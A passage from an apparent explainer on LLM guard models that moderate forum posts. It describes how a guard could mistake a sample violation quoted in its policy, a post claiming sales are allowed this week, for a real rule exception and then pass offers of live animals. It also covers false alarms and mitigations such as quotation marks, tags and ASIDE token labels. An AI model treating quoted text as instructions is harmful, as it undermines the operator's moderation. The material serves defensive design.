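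Misreading the sample violation in the policy could do more damage than misreading a post. If the guard overlooks the quotation marks around the sample, it may treat the statement that sales are allowed this week as a real exception, since it appears where the operator would put one. The seller's remark affects only the seller's post, but the sample is in the prompt for every post, so even without an attack, the operator's own example might lead the guard to pass all offers of live animals.

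None of the studies above measures how often a guard mistakes a sample in its policy for a rule. The operator can check by running a set of plain offers with and without the sample. If more offers pass with it, the guard may be making this mistake.

Role markers cannot prevent the problem, because one marker covers the whole system message, including the sample posts. ASIDE labels individual tokens, so software could in principle mark the sample posts as data even though they are in the policy. With an ordinary guard model, the operator can set them apart only with quotation marks, tags and headings.

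The sample violations in a policy can also cause false alarms. If the forum publishes its policy and a member quotes one of the samples in a reply to a newcomer, a guard that classifies posts by their resemblance to the samples may flag the reply.

The operator can avoid much of this by describing directives instead of quoting them. For example, the policy could prohibit "posts claiming that the moderators have suspended a rule". The guard would lose a concrete example, which may make the clause harder to apply. But the operator could still quote ordinary offers of animals, since an offer to sell two snakes does not look like a rule even without quotation marks.
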